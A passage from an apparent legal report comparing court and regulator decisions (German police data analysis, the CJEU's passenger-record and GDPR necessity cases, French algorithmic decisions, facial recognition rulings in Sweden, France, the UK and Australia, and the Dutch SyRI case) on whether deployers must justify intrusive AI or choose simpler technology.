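The Court saw nothing unusual in police officers combining information from different sources, which they have always done. But the rules on purpose limitation date from a time when people did this work by hand, which limited what they could learn. Software can assemble a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have put together from the files. The Court concluded that such analysis may intrude more than the original collection of the data did, and that purpose limitation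 alone might then be too weak a protection.

The degree of intrusion (I in the earlier necessity test) therefore depends on the method as well as the data. Two systems that read identical files can have different values of I.

### What makes a method more or less intrusive

The Court assessed methods by how much personal information they can generate, how often they make mistakes, how likely they are to discriminate and how hard it is to check how they reach their results. It then described features that make the interference more or less severe.

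| Feature | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | A search term drawn from known facts | No such term; the software looks for statistical oddities |
| People searched for | Specific people with a factual link to the threat | Nobody in particular |
| Matching steps | A few, programmed in advance | Many, with results matched again automatically |
| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A machine's evaluation of a person |
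| Learning | The software applies set profiles | The software refines profiles or creates its own |

Suppose a detective enters the number plate of a car seen near several burglaries, and the software returns every record that contains it. This is close to what the Court called rudimentary cross-checking. The detective knows why the plate matters and can read the records to check whether the match is correct.

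Now suppose the software searches all the files for unusual patterns and finds that some people's phones were often near burgled streets. It then links those people to their acquaintances and ranks everyone by how dangerous they seem. The police had no reason to look for any of them. A delivery driver could rank near the top, and the officers might not be able to find out why.

Open searches of this kind worried the Court largely because they can direct the police towards people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. It held that the police may search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns only if they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits the methods they may use.

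Self-learning systems, which the Court equated with artificial intelligence, can be particularly intrusive because they may go beyond the profiles officers use and evaluate people in ways nobody programmed. The Court warned that state oversight of the technology could become impossible. It was also concerned about discrimination and about private companies or foreign states gaining access to the data through their software.

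The Court observed that conventional, rigidly programmed software can also be too complex for its users, or the people it affects, to understand. It required a protective legal framework for intrusive methods of that kind too.

### Strict grounds or restricted methods

The judgment lets a legislature choose whether to limit when police may use a powerful system or to limit the methods and data the system may use. The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the grounds for it must be.

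| Severity of the analysis | What the law has to require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold of danger |
| No deeper insight than police could gain by hand, more slowly | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

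An identifiable danger requires specific facts that indicate what sort of incident may occur within a foreseeable time and point to particular people whom the police can target. A general expectation that crime will happen is not enough. In a plot to bomb a station, for example, the police might know the station and two of the plotters but not the date.

The laws of Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limit on data or methods, so the Court assessed them as authorising very serious interference. Laws that authorise such interference must require an identifiable danger, and these did not. Both allowed police to analyse data only in "justified individual cases", but this restriction could have little effect. Hesse's police assumed that for some types of crime there would always be further offences, and routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis.

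The Court held that a statute must expressly rule out self-learning systems if the legislature wants to make the interference less severe so that police may analyse data before an identifiable danger exists. Elsewhere in police work, the Court allowed these systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the difficulty of checking them, but it did not specify all of those safeguards. It left open whether a statute that requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest must also restrict the analytical methods.

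The Court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It let Hesse use its power until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only where there was a concrete suspicion of a particularly serious crime and similar crimes were expected that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. Officers had to justify each analysis in writing and exclude data from the most intrusive surveillance, such as bugged homes. The interim order did not restrict Gotham's analytical methods. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Court's press release, notes that the interim conditions did not dictate the content of the new law.

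### Limits in the law and limits in the software

Hamburg had tried to exclude self-learning algorithms by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation" in its statute, but the Court found no real difference between the two words. The governments also argued that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist and that the police had no plans to use everything the law allowed. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the severity of the interference depends on what the law permits, even if the police cannot yet do it.

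The ruling gives some support to the idea that surplus capability matters before anyone uses it, because the Court counted unused possibilities against the two laws. But those possibilities were legal powers. If Hesse had replaced Gotham with a basic search tool without changing its statute, the statute would still have been unconstitutional, because the police could have bought a stronger tool later.

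The Court said it is not enough for the police to configure their software to perform only simple matching; the law itself must restrict the method. A legislature could probably comply with the judgment and let the police keep using Gotham if the statute defined a small set of permitted functions. The Court also wanted technical safeguards, such as separate datasets and restricted access, to make sure that legal limits on data worked in practice.

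In the council example, this resembles a rule that the letter sorter may only choose a department, backed by software that accepts only twelve labels. It does not obviously require a model that cannot write a letter.

### Why the necessity step did so little

The Court dealt with necessity in a single sentence, finding that automated analysis can produce useful intelligence for preventing crime that less intrusive means could not produce as effectively. The rest of its analysis, including its detailed discussion of methods, came at the balancing step.

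One reason is that the Court accepted the laws' aim of uncovering signs of serious crime that might otherwise stay hidden in police data. A simpler search would miss some of these signs, so it could not be equally effective. The Court does not appear to have compared Gotham with any particular weaker platform, and given this aim, the comparison would probably have been short.

The Court also reasoned more generally that, where no specific danger has arisen, a more open-ended search is more likely to detect signs of one. Such a search is also more intrusive, so a less intrusive one will rarely be equally effective. The same may be true of many AI systems valued for finding things that nobody thought to look for. It is less true of the council's letter sorter, which has a fixed list of correct answers.

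Because the German judgment relies on balancing, it is a weaker basis for requiring narrower AI. The court has to decide how much effectiveness the state should give up, and if the threat is serious enough, it may not require the state to give up any. Under the judgment, a bomb plot could justify a method that would be unlawful in a general search for future burglars.

### The EU judgment on airline passengers

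The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had considered self-learning systems eight months earlier, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Belgium's constitutional court had referred the case, which concerned the EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records. These are airlines' booking records, which include travel dates, contact details, payment information and baggage. Airlines send them to a national police unit, which screens passengers for possible links to terrorism or serious crime.

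Screening software compares each passenger's record with databases or with "pre-determined" criteria, which work like a profile. The European Commission's example, which Gerards quotes in her commentary on the case, is a passenger on a known drug-smuggling route who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. If the software finds a match, a person has to review the result before the unit passes it to other authorities.

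Like the German court, the CJEU treated the method as part of the interference, holding that the extent of the interference caused by automated analysis essentially depends on the models, criteria and databases used. It also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were false matches. The court did not think this made the screening unsuitable for its aim, since the screening had identified some passengers who did present a risk, but the errors made human review essential.

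The CJEU upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. One provision allowed the police unit to check passengers against "relevant databases", which could have included intelligence agencies' files. The CJEU thought this could lead to data mining and detailed profiles of people merely because they planned to fly. It therefore limited the checks to databases on people or objects that authorities were seeking or had placed under an alert.

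In paragraph 194, the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" precludes self-learning (machine learning) systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. For example, if a system doubled the weight given to cash payments on its own, the new weight would not have been set in advance.

This exclusion rests on the wording of one directive. It does not establish that EU law generally forbids police to use machine learning, and the same argument would not apply to a statute without the word "pre-determined".

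Paragraph 195 adds a reason that does not depend on the directive's wording. Because artificial intelligence is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger. A human reviewer could not then usefully check the match, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, especially when challenging the match as discriminatory. The EU legislature could delete "pre-determined" from the directive, but it could not remove Article 47 in the same way. The German court cited this paragraph in describing how machine learning can become hard to scrutinise.

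Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage on machine learning "rather ambiguous". On her reading, it seems to allow machine learning to help set the criteria, but only under very strict conditions. She explains that developers train an algorithm on past data, check it and put it into use, so it resembles a snapshot, though some algorithms then keep updating themselves from new data. Paragraph 194 clearly covers an algorithm that updates itself without review, but it is less clear whether it covers a snapshot that a person has tested and approved.

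The reason in paragraph 195 does not depend on this difference. If nobody can explain why an algorithm picked out a passenger, it matters little to the passenger when the algorithm last changed. A narrow reading of paragraph 194 would therefore permit some systems that paragraph 195 gives good reasons to reject.

Gerards also doubts that human review solves the problem. Officials who design or apply profiles from their own experience may rely on stereotypes, and it is far from obvious that they would make fewer mistakes than an algorithm. She puts more trust in the CJEU's procedural requirements, such as proper documentation and giving courts and regulators access to the criteria and programs. If she is right, replacing a complex system with human judgment or a simple list of rules written by officers would not necessarily protect passengers better.

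### Algorithms in French administrative decisions

France's constitutional court set a similar limit outside policing in 2018. Senators had challenged a data protection law that let public authorities make more kinds of decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority would not know which rules a decision was based on.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld a provision allowing administrative authorities to make some decisions by algorithm alone, because of its safeguards. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal may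 not rely solely on the algorithm. The law also excluded decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The court then stated that these safeguards require the authority to control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the case. An authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

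An authority may still use such an algorithm to assist an official who makes the decision. It may also be able to rely on a learning system alone, if the authority approves each change and can explain the results. The Conseil constitutionnel considered whether rights were guaranteed and whether the government had given up its power to make rules. It did not ask whether a simpler system would have worked equally well.

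### A language model with fixed weights

The three decisions came before police forces had much reason to think about large language models. Suppose a force now installs one on its own computers. The developer has finished training it, so using it does not change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It can also translate, write code and discuss poetry, none of which the police need.

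At least on the narrow reading of paragraph 194, the model is not self-learning, because using it does not change it. But an agent may save notes about earlier cases and consult them later, which can alter its assessments while the weights stay the same. If nobody reviews the notes, the agent looks much like a system that modifies its own criteria. And if the force rents the model over the internet, the provider may replace it with a new version. Humans would have intervened, but they would work for the provider, whereas the French decision requires control and validation by the authority. The force could deal with both problems by turning off the agent's memory and insisting on a fixed version of the model.

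Opacity is harder to deal with, because fixing a model's weights makes it stable but not understandable. If the force asks which people in its files are likely to become violent, the model may give a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. An officer could not tell from that explanation how much weight the model had given to a person's address or surname. The concern in paragraph 195 therefore applies in full. The French duty to explain also applies if the answer is the sole basis for an administrative decision. The criteria would not be "pre-determined" in any ordinary sense either, because officers could list them in the model's instructions but would not have set the weight of each.

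German law is less clear on whether such a model counts as self-learning. The Court used "self-learning" as another name for artificial intelligence, which suggests that the term covers any model made by machine learning. But its reasons mostly concern software that keeps refining profiles or creating new ones, so they apply less well to a model with fixed weights. The classification may not matter much for the list of violent people, because the search is open and produces a machine's evaluation of individuals, and those features make the interference serious whether or not the software is self-learning.

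If the officer instead asks the same model only to find and quote every statement that mentions a certain blue van, the officer can check whether each quoted passage mentions the van. The model might still miss a statement, which is a problem of accuracy. The task begins with a known fact, involves one step and does not evaluate anyone. Apart from the model's possible classification as self-learning, the task resembles the cross-checking that the German court considered least intrusive, even though the model could do many other things.

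A small model that can only calculate a person's risk of committing violence is a narrow system, and it has almost no surplus capability if the police bought it for that purpose. But it would still produce a machine's evaluation of individuals, perhaps one that nobody can explain. On the courts' reasoning, it is likely to be a more serious interference than the general-purpose model looking for the van.

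The judgments only indirectly support a duty to choose a narrow model. The courts objected to opacity, to systems that change themselves and, in Germany, to open searches and machine evaluations of people. None objected that a system could perform too many tasks. The German court came closest when it criticised laws that let police use practically any existing method, but legislators could answer that criticism by listing the permitted functions in the statute.

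A more general model might be more opaque, and proponents of narrower systems could argue that it usually is, but they would need evidence about the particular systems. Keyword rules are easy to inspect, whereas a specialised neural network may be about as hard to explain as a language model. The council's trained classifier and its restricted general-purpose model would probably get similar results under the German court's factors, though the judgment concerns police powers and would apply to a post room only by analogy.

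### German law since 2023

The 2023 judgment left German legislatures wide discretion, and Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a variety of new federal and state rules since then. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, reports that police in several states already use automated data analysis and that federal bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach objects that the bills do nothing to stop officers from searching masses of data for a small amount of relevant information, and that they leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

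A separate federal proposal would add sections 98d and 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure, letting investigators search for people by biometric data and analyse data automatically. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises the bill for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. Brüning also argues that the bill prepares the ground for platforms like Gotham, and that the technology then helps determine which patterns seem suspicious and which investigations follow. The 2023 decision concerned prevention, so its threshold of an identifiable danger does not apply directly to investigating past crimes, for which the police traditionally need a suspicion. The Court's account of what makes a method intrusive should be easier to apply there.

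Some critics think the data deserve more attention than the methods. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the Court explained at length how a legislature can reduce the severity of data analysis, and they find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this guidance. They consider the choice of which datasets to include an especially effective way to reduce severity.

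Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the police seriously interfere with people's rights by merging their data into a permanent pool, even before running any analysis. The pool includes data about victims, witnesses and people with no involvement in a crime. Botta considers the laws that authorise it unconstitutional because they set no time limits for storage and no threshold for adding data. If this is correct, using a less capable analytical model would leave much of the problem unresolved, since the pool would be just as large.

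Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that automated data analysis is opening security law to AI, and that the tools will regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Pfeffer considers the constitutional limits still largely unsettled.

Bäuerle reports that constitutional complaints against two of the new laws were pending before the Federal Constitutional Court in September 2026. The Court does not appear to have ruled on them since. One of the pending cases is 1 BvR 1557/24. A judgment could settle whether a legislature must restrict analytical methods even where police may act only on an identifiable danger, and whether a model that has stopped learning still counts as a self-learning system.

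## Courts and regulators comparing a technology with a simpler one

The necessity test applies to private companies in the EU mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an organisation process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Every ground except consent requires the processing to be "necessary" for something, such as performing a contract, carrying out a public task or pursuing a legitimate interest. The council in the letter-sorting example would probably rely on its public task, and a private insurer with similar post on its legitimate interests. Regulators and courts have used this requirement to reject face scanners where a roll-call, a badge or a key fob would have been enough, though other face scanners have survived similar challenges.

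### What "necessary" means for a public body and for a company

Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, asked the authorities to delete his entry in the central register of foreign nationals, which recorded his passports, his residence status and his journeys in and out of the country. Germany had no such central register of its own citizens, although some 7,700 district registers covered every inhabitant. In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that "necessary" has an independent meaning in EU law, which cannot vary between member states.

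The same register could pass the necessity test for one purpose and fail it for another. For administering residence rights, a central register could be necessary if it helped officials apply the law more effectively than the simpler district registers, even if those already held all the relevant data. For statistics, officials needed only anonymous information, so keeping data on identifiable people for that purpose could never be necessary. Using the register to fight crime failed on a separate ground, discrimination, because it systematically recorded foreigners but not Germans, who also commit crimes.

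In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU applied the test to a company. Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook linking users' accounts with data from Meta's other services and from outside websites and apps. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, because it had promised them personalised content. The CJEU held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's main subject matter, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. Personalised content might be useful, but Meta could apparently offer an equivalent social network without it. If a contract covers several services that can operate separately, each needs its own justification. So an insurer that adds a chat assistant to its policies could not use the assistant's need for data to justify processing data for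 the policy itself.

Meta also relied on its legitimate interests. A court must then check that the company's interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less. This is the necessity test from constitutional law, including its condition of equal effectiveness, and it binds a private deployer. Personalised advertising failed the balancing test that follows, because users of a free social network do not reasonably expect such extensive tracking without their consent. Given the scale of the processing, the court also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights. That doubt may matter to an AI provider that hopes to train its next model on a client's letters.

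A later case involved a much smaller intrusion. SNCF Connect, the French railway's ticket seller, made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" and used the answer to personalise its messages. Mousse, an association, complained to the French regulator, which found nothing wrong. The CJEU's press release on the resulting judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), explains that the company could have used a generic greeting, which the court considered "workable and less intrusive". *CJEU finds customer's title is not necessary data* (2025), by the law firm Covington, notes that the court applied the "just as effectively" condition to the contract ground as well as to legitimate interests. *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that the ruling considerably limits companies' freedom to design their business processes.

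Some data get stronger protection. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion and other sensitive matters, and biometric data used to identify people, unless a listed exception applies. A separate directive lets police process such data only where "strictly necessary". In March 2026 the CJEU applied that directive to the case of a man who refused to give his fingerprints after Paris police detained him over a demonstration. According to the court's *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely* (2026), police need more than reasonable suspicion of an offence. They must assess each case and give clear reasons, however brief, and the law may not make collection automatic. The campaign group EDRi gives an identity card as an example of a less intrusive way to establish identity.

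### Roll-calls, badges and key fobs

In autumn 2018, a secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. A camera registered them as they entered the classroom. The school board estimated that replacing the roll-call would save the school about 17,000 hours a year. Sweden's data protection authority fined the board 200,000 kronor in August 2019.

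The authority accepted that the school had to track attendance, but found that the school could do so in ways that intruded less on pupils' privacy. It did not treat the pupils' consent to the trial as freely given, because they depended on the school. It also criticised the board for its risk assessment and for not consulting the authority beforehand.

The comparison was easy in one respect, since teachers were already taking attendance without cameras. But the board had claimed that the roll-call took too long, not that it failed to record who was present. If saving teachers' time was part of the purpose, the roll-call was less effective, and the authority could reject the cameras only by treating that time as a matter of convenience or by finding the saving too small to justify scanning children's faces. The decision does not separate these two arguments very clearly.

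A regional council in southern France approved a trial of facial recognition at the gates of two secondary schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. The system was meant to help staff keep intruders out and let pupils in faster. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and several other organisations challenged the trial, and the Marseille administrative court annulled the council's decision in February 2020.

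The court held that the region had no power to launch the trial, because supervising pupils was a matter for the schools. It also found that the pupils' consent was not free. On necessity, it held that the region had not shown that badge checks, combined with video surveillance if necessary, would fail to achieve its aims "sufficiently effectively". That is an easier standard for the alternative to meet than "just as effectively". Badge checks could be a little slower, or occasionally admit a pupil with a borrowed card, and still meet it. The court had other reasons to annul the trial, so its decision did not have to rest on this comparison alone.

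The UK Information Commissioner made a similar comparison in a workplace case. Serco Leisure used face and fingerprint scans to record when more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites arrived and left, so that it could pay them correctly. In February 2024 the Commissioner ordered the company and several associated organisations to stop the scans and destroy the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep. UK law still uses the GDPR's wording on necessity.

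Serco argued that paper sheets were prone to errors and that employees could use cards or fobs to clock in for each other. Fingerprint scans are more effective at preventing this, because employees cannot lend each other their fingerprints. The Commissioner answered that Serco had produced no evidence of widespread abuse and had not explained why it could not discipline the employees who cheated instead. Employees also had no clear way to opt out and were in a weak position to object to their employer.

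The Commissioner's reasoning suggests that a deployer who says a simpler tool fails in some cases has to show how often those cases arise. If fobs would have allowed three false entries a year across 38 leisure centres, it would be hard to call them less effective at getting people paid. Similarly, if the council defends its restricted general-purpose model by pointing to letters in Polish, it would need to know how many such letters arrive.

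### Live facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a case over two deployments in Cardiff, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist, and the software would have discarded his biometric data almost immediately.

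British courts ask whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without "unacceptably compromising" the objective, and then whether the chosen measure strikes a fair balance. In 2019 the High Court found that the police had met this test when they used facial recognition cameras openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, to look for particular people. The first of the two deployments led to two arrests, and nobody was wrongfully arrested at either.

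On appeal, Bridges argued that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not only on him. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020 and left the finding of proportionality in place. It considered the effect on each passer-by negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not become weighty just because many people experience it. This is debatable, since a system that scans half a million people may change how a city feels to live in even if no single scan does much harm.

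Bridges nevertheless won the case. The Court of Appeal held that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It could fix all of these faults with better rules and testing, without switching to a less capable system. Legislatures could comply with the German judgment on police data analysis in much the same way.

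### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, used facial recognition in more than 60 shops between 2018 and 2021. Its cameras captured every customer's face, and software compared it with a database of people Bunnings considered a threat because of earlier violence or theft. If there was no match, the system deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

Australian law generally requires consent to collect sensitive information, except when an organisation reasonably believes the collection is necessary to deal with unlawful activity. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings' use of facial recognition did not qualify for the exception. *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, published by her office, the OAIC, quotes her calling the system "the most intrusive option", which interfered with the privacy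 of every visitor, not just high-risk people.

Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, where the result depended largely on how the problem was described. The Commissioner argued that it was retail crime in general. First-time offenders are not in any database, so facial recognition does nothing about them. She had already observed in OAIC's *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision* that the technology addressed only a small portion of the stores' security threats. Bunnings described the problem as repeat offending by people it already knew about.

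On 4 February 2026 the tribunal accepted Bunnings' description. Guards, ordinary cameras and locked cabinets may reduce theft, but they cannot recognise a known offender at the door. *Balancing privacy and surveillance in commercial settings* (Black and O'Grady, 2026) reports that the tribunal concluded no other security control could achieve the same function and outcome. The stores' size, their many entrances and stock that a thief can use as weapons, such as axes and drills, added to the difficulty. The tribunal also relied on evidence that the system had produced a significant number of matches and that it deleted other customers' data almost immediately.

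The Australian statute made Bunnings' task easier than it would have been in the EU. King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that Bunnings did not have to prove that facial recognition was objectively necessary, only that it had reasonable grounds for believing so. The tribunal therefore did not have to choose between reasonable views on whether it was necessary. A European company relying on its legitimate interests has to show objective necessity, so the same evidence might produce different results in Australia and the EU.

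The tribunal still upheld findings that Bunnings had failed to tell customers clearly about the technology, had left it out of its privacy policy and had not carried out a formal risk assessment. Vladimirova warned in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the ruling might spread the technology to other shops and privately owned spaces. The Commissioner did not appeal, and the litigation is now over. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* tells retailers to treat the ruling as a case study, not as permission to use the technology.

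A second Australian case is still open. Kmart, a discount chain with the same parent company as Bunnings, scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its stores to detect refund fraud. In August 2025 the Commissioner found this unlawful. Squire Patton Boggs' *Facial recognition in the spotlight again* lists the alternatives she identified, including more staff oversight, moving the returns counters, electronic tags on goods and a stricter refund policy. She also found that the system had significant practical limits and could not detect every kind of refund fraud.

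iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that Kmart's owner, Wesfarmers, says refund-related incidents rose sharply once Kmart could no longer use the system. If the rise is real and was caused by the loss of the system, it suggests that Kmart's remaining measures were less effective. It is weak evidence about the Commissioner's alternatives unless Kmart had adopted them. The tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart may find it harder than Bunnings did to show that nothing else would work, because a shop can check a receipt or a tag without identifying the customer.

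### SyRI and the question of subsidiarity

Dutch lawyers use the word "subsidiarity" for the test of whether a milder means would achieve the same aim, which they treat separately from the rest of proportionality. In EU law, the word usually refers to whether the EU or its member states should act. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had to consider subsidiarity in a challenge by six organisations to the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

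*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how SyRI worked. Public bodies sent data to a central bureau, which replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with risk indicators. The bureau then restored the names of people who looked suspicious and sent their details to the ministry for further study. The law allowed 17 categories of data, each of which could include a lot of information. The government kept the risk model and the algorithm secret, even from the court, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid them.

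The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that it made sense to use new technology for it. But it found that the law did not meet the requirements of "necessity, proportionality and subsidiarity" under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law was not transparent or verifiable enough for the court to conclude that the interference was necessary. The law also did too little to limit the data and carried a risk of discrimination, especially as the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

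The government lost because it could not show that its interference was justified. The court did not identify a simpler system that the government should have used, and it could hardly have done so. Nobody can tell whether a short list of rules would catch as much fraud as a secret model without knowing what the model does and how well it works. For a deployer, being unable to justify its own system may be a greater risk than the existence of a simpler alternative. A council that rents a general-purpose model and has never measured its accuracy would have little to offer a court that asked it to justify the interference, as the court in The Hague did.

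SyRI may also have been technically simple. The few indicators that the government made public include a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year and ownership of several garages and vehicles, both of which ordinary rules could detect. The Dutch court saw no sign that the system used deep learning, but noted that the law left room for it. The German Constitutional Court later did something similar when it took into account analytical powers that the police had not used. The Dutch court was troubled by the broad scope of the law and the data, which a legislature could have narrowed without changing the algorithm.

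### What decided the outcomes

The table lists the purpose as each court or regulator understood it, the simpler alternative it considered, and the evidence it had about how well the technology and the alternative would work.

| Case | Purpose | Simpler means | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå | Record attendance | Roll-call | Teachers already used it | Fine |
| Marseille | Control entry to schools | Badges, perhaps with video | No proof that badges would fall short | Trial annulled |
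| Serco | Record working hours | Cards or fobs | No proof of widespread cheating | Order to stop |
| Kmart | Detect refund fraud | Tags, staff checks, stricter refunds | Scanner of limited use | Unlawful, under review |
| Cardiff | Find people on a watchlist | None decisive | Two arrests at one deployment | Proportionate, but unlawful on other grounds |
| Bunnings | Recognise known offenders | None that did the same job | Many matches | Allowed, with breaches over notice and planning |
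| SyRI | Detect welfare fraud | None named | Court could not inspect the model | Law incompatible with privacy |

The description of the purpose probably mattered most. People had long recorded attendance and working hours and controlled entry to buildings without biometric technology, so an alternative was easy to find. Bunnings and South Wales Police described their purpose as recognising particular faces among a crowd of strangers, which is almost exactly what facial recognition does. If the tribunal had instead asked how to reduce theft and violence in hardware stores, guards and locked cabinets would have been real alternatives. The council would gain the same advantage as Bunnings and the police by describing its purpose as improving correspondence.

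A simpler tool in ordinary use, such as a teacher calling a register, is also much more persuasive than one that has only been proposed. If the simpler tool has a record of failure, however, that record can support the more capable technology. In a Romanian case, residents had put cameras in the common parts of an apartment block after burglaries and vandalism continued despite an intercom and card system at the entrance. Novovic cites the CJEU's 2019 judgment as an example of earlier measures having "proved to be insufficient". The court still expected the residents to consider whether the cameras could run only at night or blur some areas. A council that has used a classifier for two years and recorded its mistakes will therefore have better evidence than one that went straight to a large language model, whichever system it defends.

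The standard was stricter for sensitive data, but sensitivity alone did not decide the cases. Bunnings and South Wales Police both processed biometric data and met their respective tests, partly because their systems kept unmatched people's data only briefly. SNCF Connect lost over collecting customers' titles, which most people would readily tell a stranger. In *Meta*, the court added that data collected together counts as sensitive if it includes even one sensitive item that cannot be separated at the time of collection. This seems to fit the council's post fairly well, since some residents write about their illnesses and the council cannot identify those letters until a person or system has read them. But it applies equally to all four sorting options, so it gives no reason to prefer the classifier.

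### The objection that any milder alternative will do

Novovic, a Norwegian law professor, criticises EU regulators for asking only whether a less intrusive alternative is conceivable. More generally, Novovic argues that regulators have begun to judge the mechanism of data processing, whereas the GDPR makes its lawfulness depend on its purpose. The dispute is about online shops that make customers open an account. The European Data Protection Board regards email and phone calls as less intrusive ways to track or change an order. Novovic replies that the Board never asks whether they work as well, for example for a customer with several orders on the way.

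If the Board's method were sound, it would rule out almost every technology. Paper files intrude less than a customer database, a call centre less than a chatbot that stores conversations, and cash on delivery less than a credit card. Novovic also distinguishes between deleting one unnecessary field from a form, as in the SNCF case, and replacing an integrated system with several separate ones that may be less secure as a whole. Replacing a general-purpose model usually looks more like the second. A council might need one program to classify messages by department, another to translate and a third to read handwriting, and it would have to maintain and secure all three.

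The point about mechanisms is the weaker part of the objection. The CJEU's formula refers to "other means", and in *Huber* the court compared mechanisms when it asked whether a central register was necessary, given that district registers might hold the same data. A rule that ignored mechanisms would also have left the Swedish authority with no basis for objecting to the cameras in Skellefteå, because recording attendance is a lawful purpose.

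The objection about effectiveness is stronger. The Swedish authority did not show that a roll-call could save 17,000 hours, and the Australian Commissioner's list of alternatives for Kmart has the same weakness. Part of the answer is that the organisation processing the data has to justify doing so, and a regulator need not run a trial to establish what the organisation should have tested itself. Serco lost largely for this reason. The alternatives in these cases were also ordinary measures already in wide use.

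That reply works only where the organisation has produced no good evidence. Suppose the council's tests show that the restricted model sorts letters slightly better than the council's best classifier. If the regulator answers that somebody could surely build a better classifier, it has not applied the CJEU's test, although it could still object at the balancing step.

### No order to replace a general-purpose model

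None of these decisions involved a general-purpose model, so none ordered a deployer to replace one with a narrower model. There appears to be no such order elsewhere. A face scanner at a school gate, for example, has hardly any surplus capability beyond identifying faces. Regulators rejected it in favour of a plastic card because of its effect on the people it scanned.

Where courts or regulators preferred the simpler tool, it also collected less personal data. A fob does not record a fingerprint, and a generic greeting does not need a customer's gender. The council's classifier and its restricted general-purpose model, by contrast, read the same letters and return the same twelve labels. *Huber* is the closest of these cases to that comparison, because the court assumed that the central and district registers might contain the same relevant data. It allowed the more powerful central register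 on condition that it worked better.

A resident's strongest objection to the restricted model under these decisions would be that an outside company processes the letters. That objection would no longer apply if the council ran the model on its own computers.

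## Rules that ask deployers to justify the AI technique they choose

Several public bodies have published texts under which an organisation should be able to explain why it chose a particular AI technique. Few of these texts are legally binding, and no regulator appears to have ordered a deployer to replace a general-purpose model with a narrower one. The criteria differ between texts and include the personal data a technique uses, the energy it consumes and the software functions it exposes to attackers.

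### France's preference for methods without machine learning

The closest thing to a rule on the choice of technique is *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), a guidance sheet for developers from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Different techniques can often do the same task with different amounts of data. Under the guidance, a method without machine learning "must be preferred" if it serves the developer's objectives. Developers also have to justify using deep learning, the type of machine learning behind large language models.

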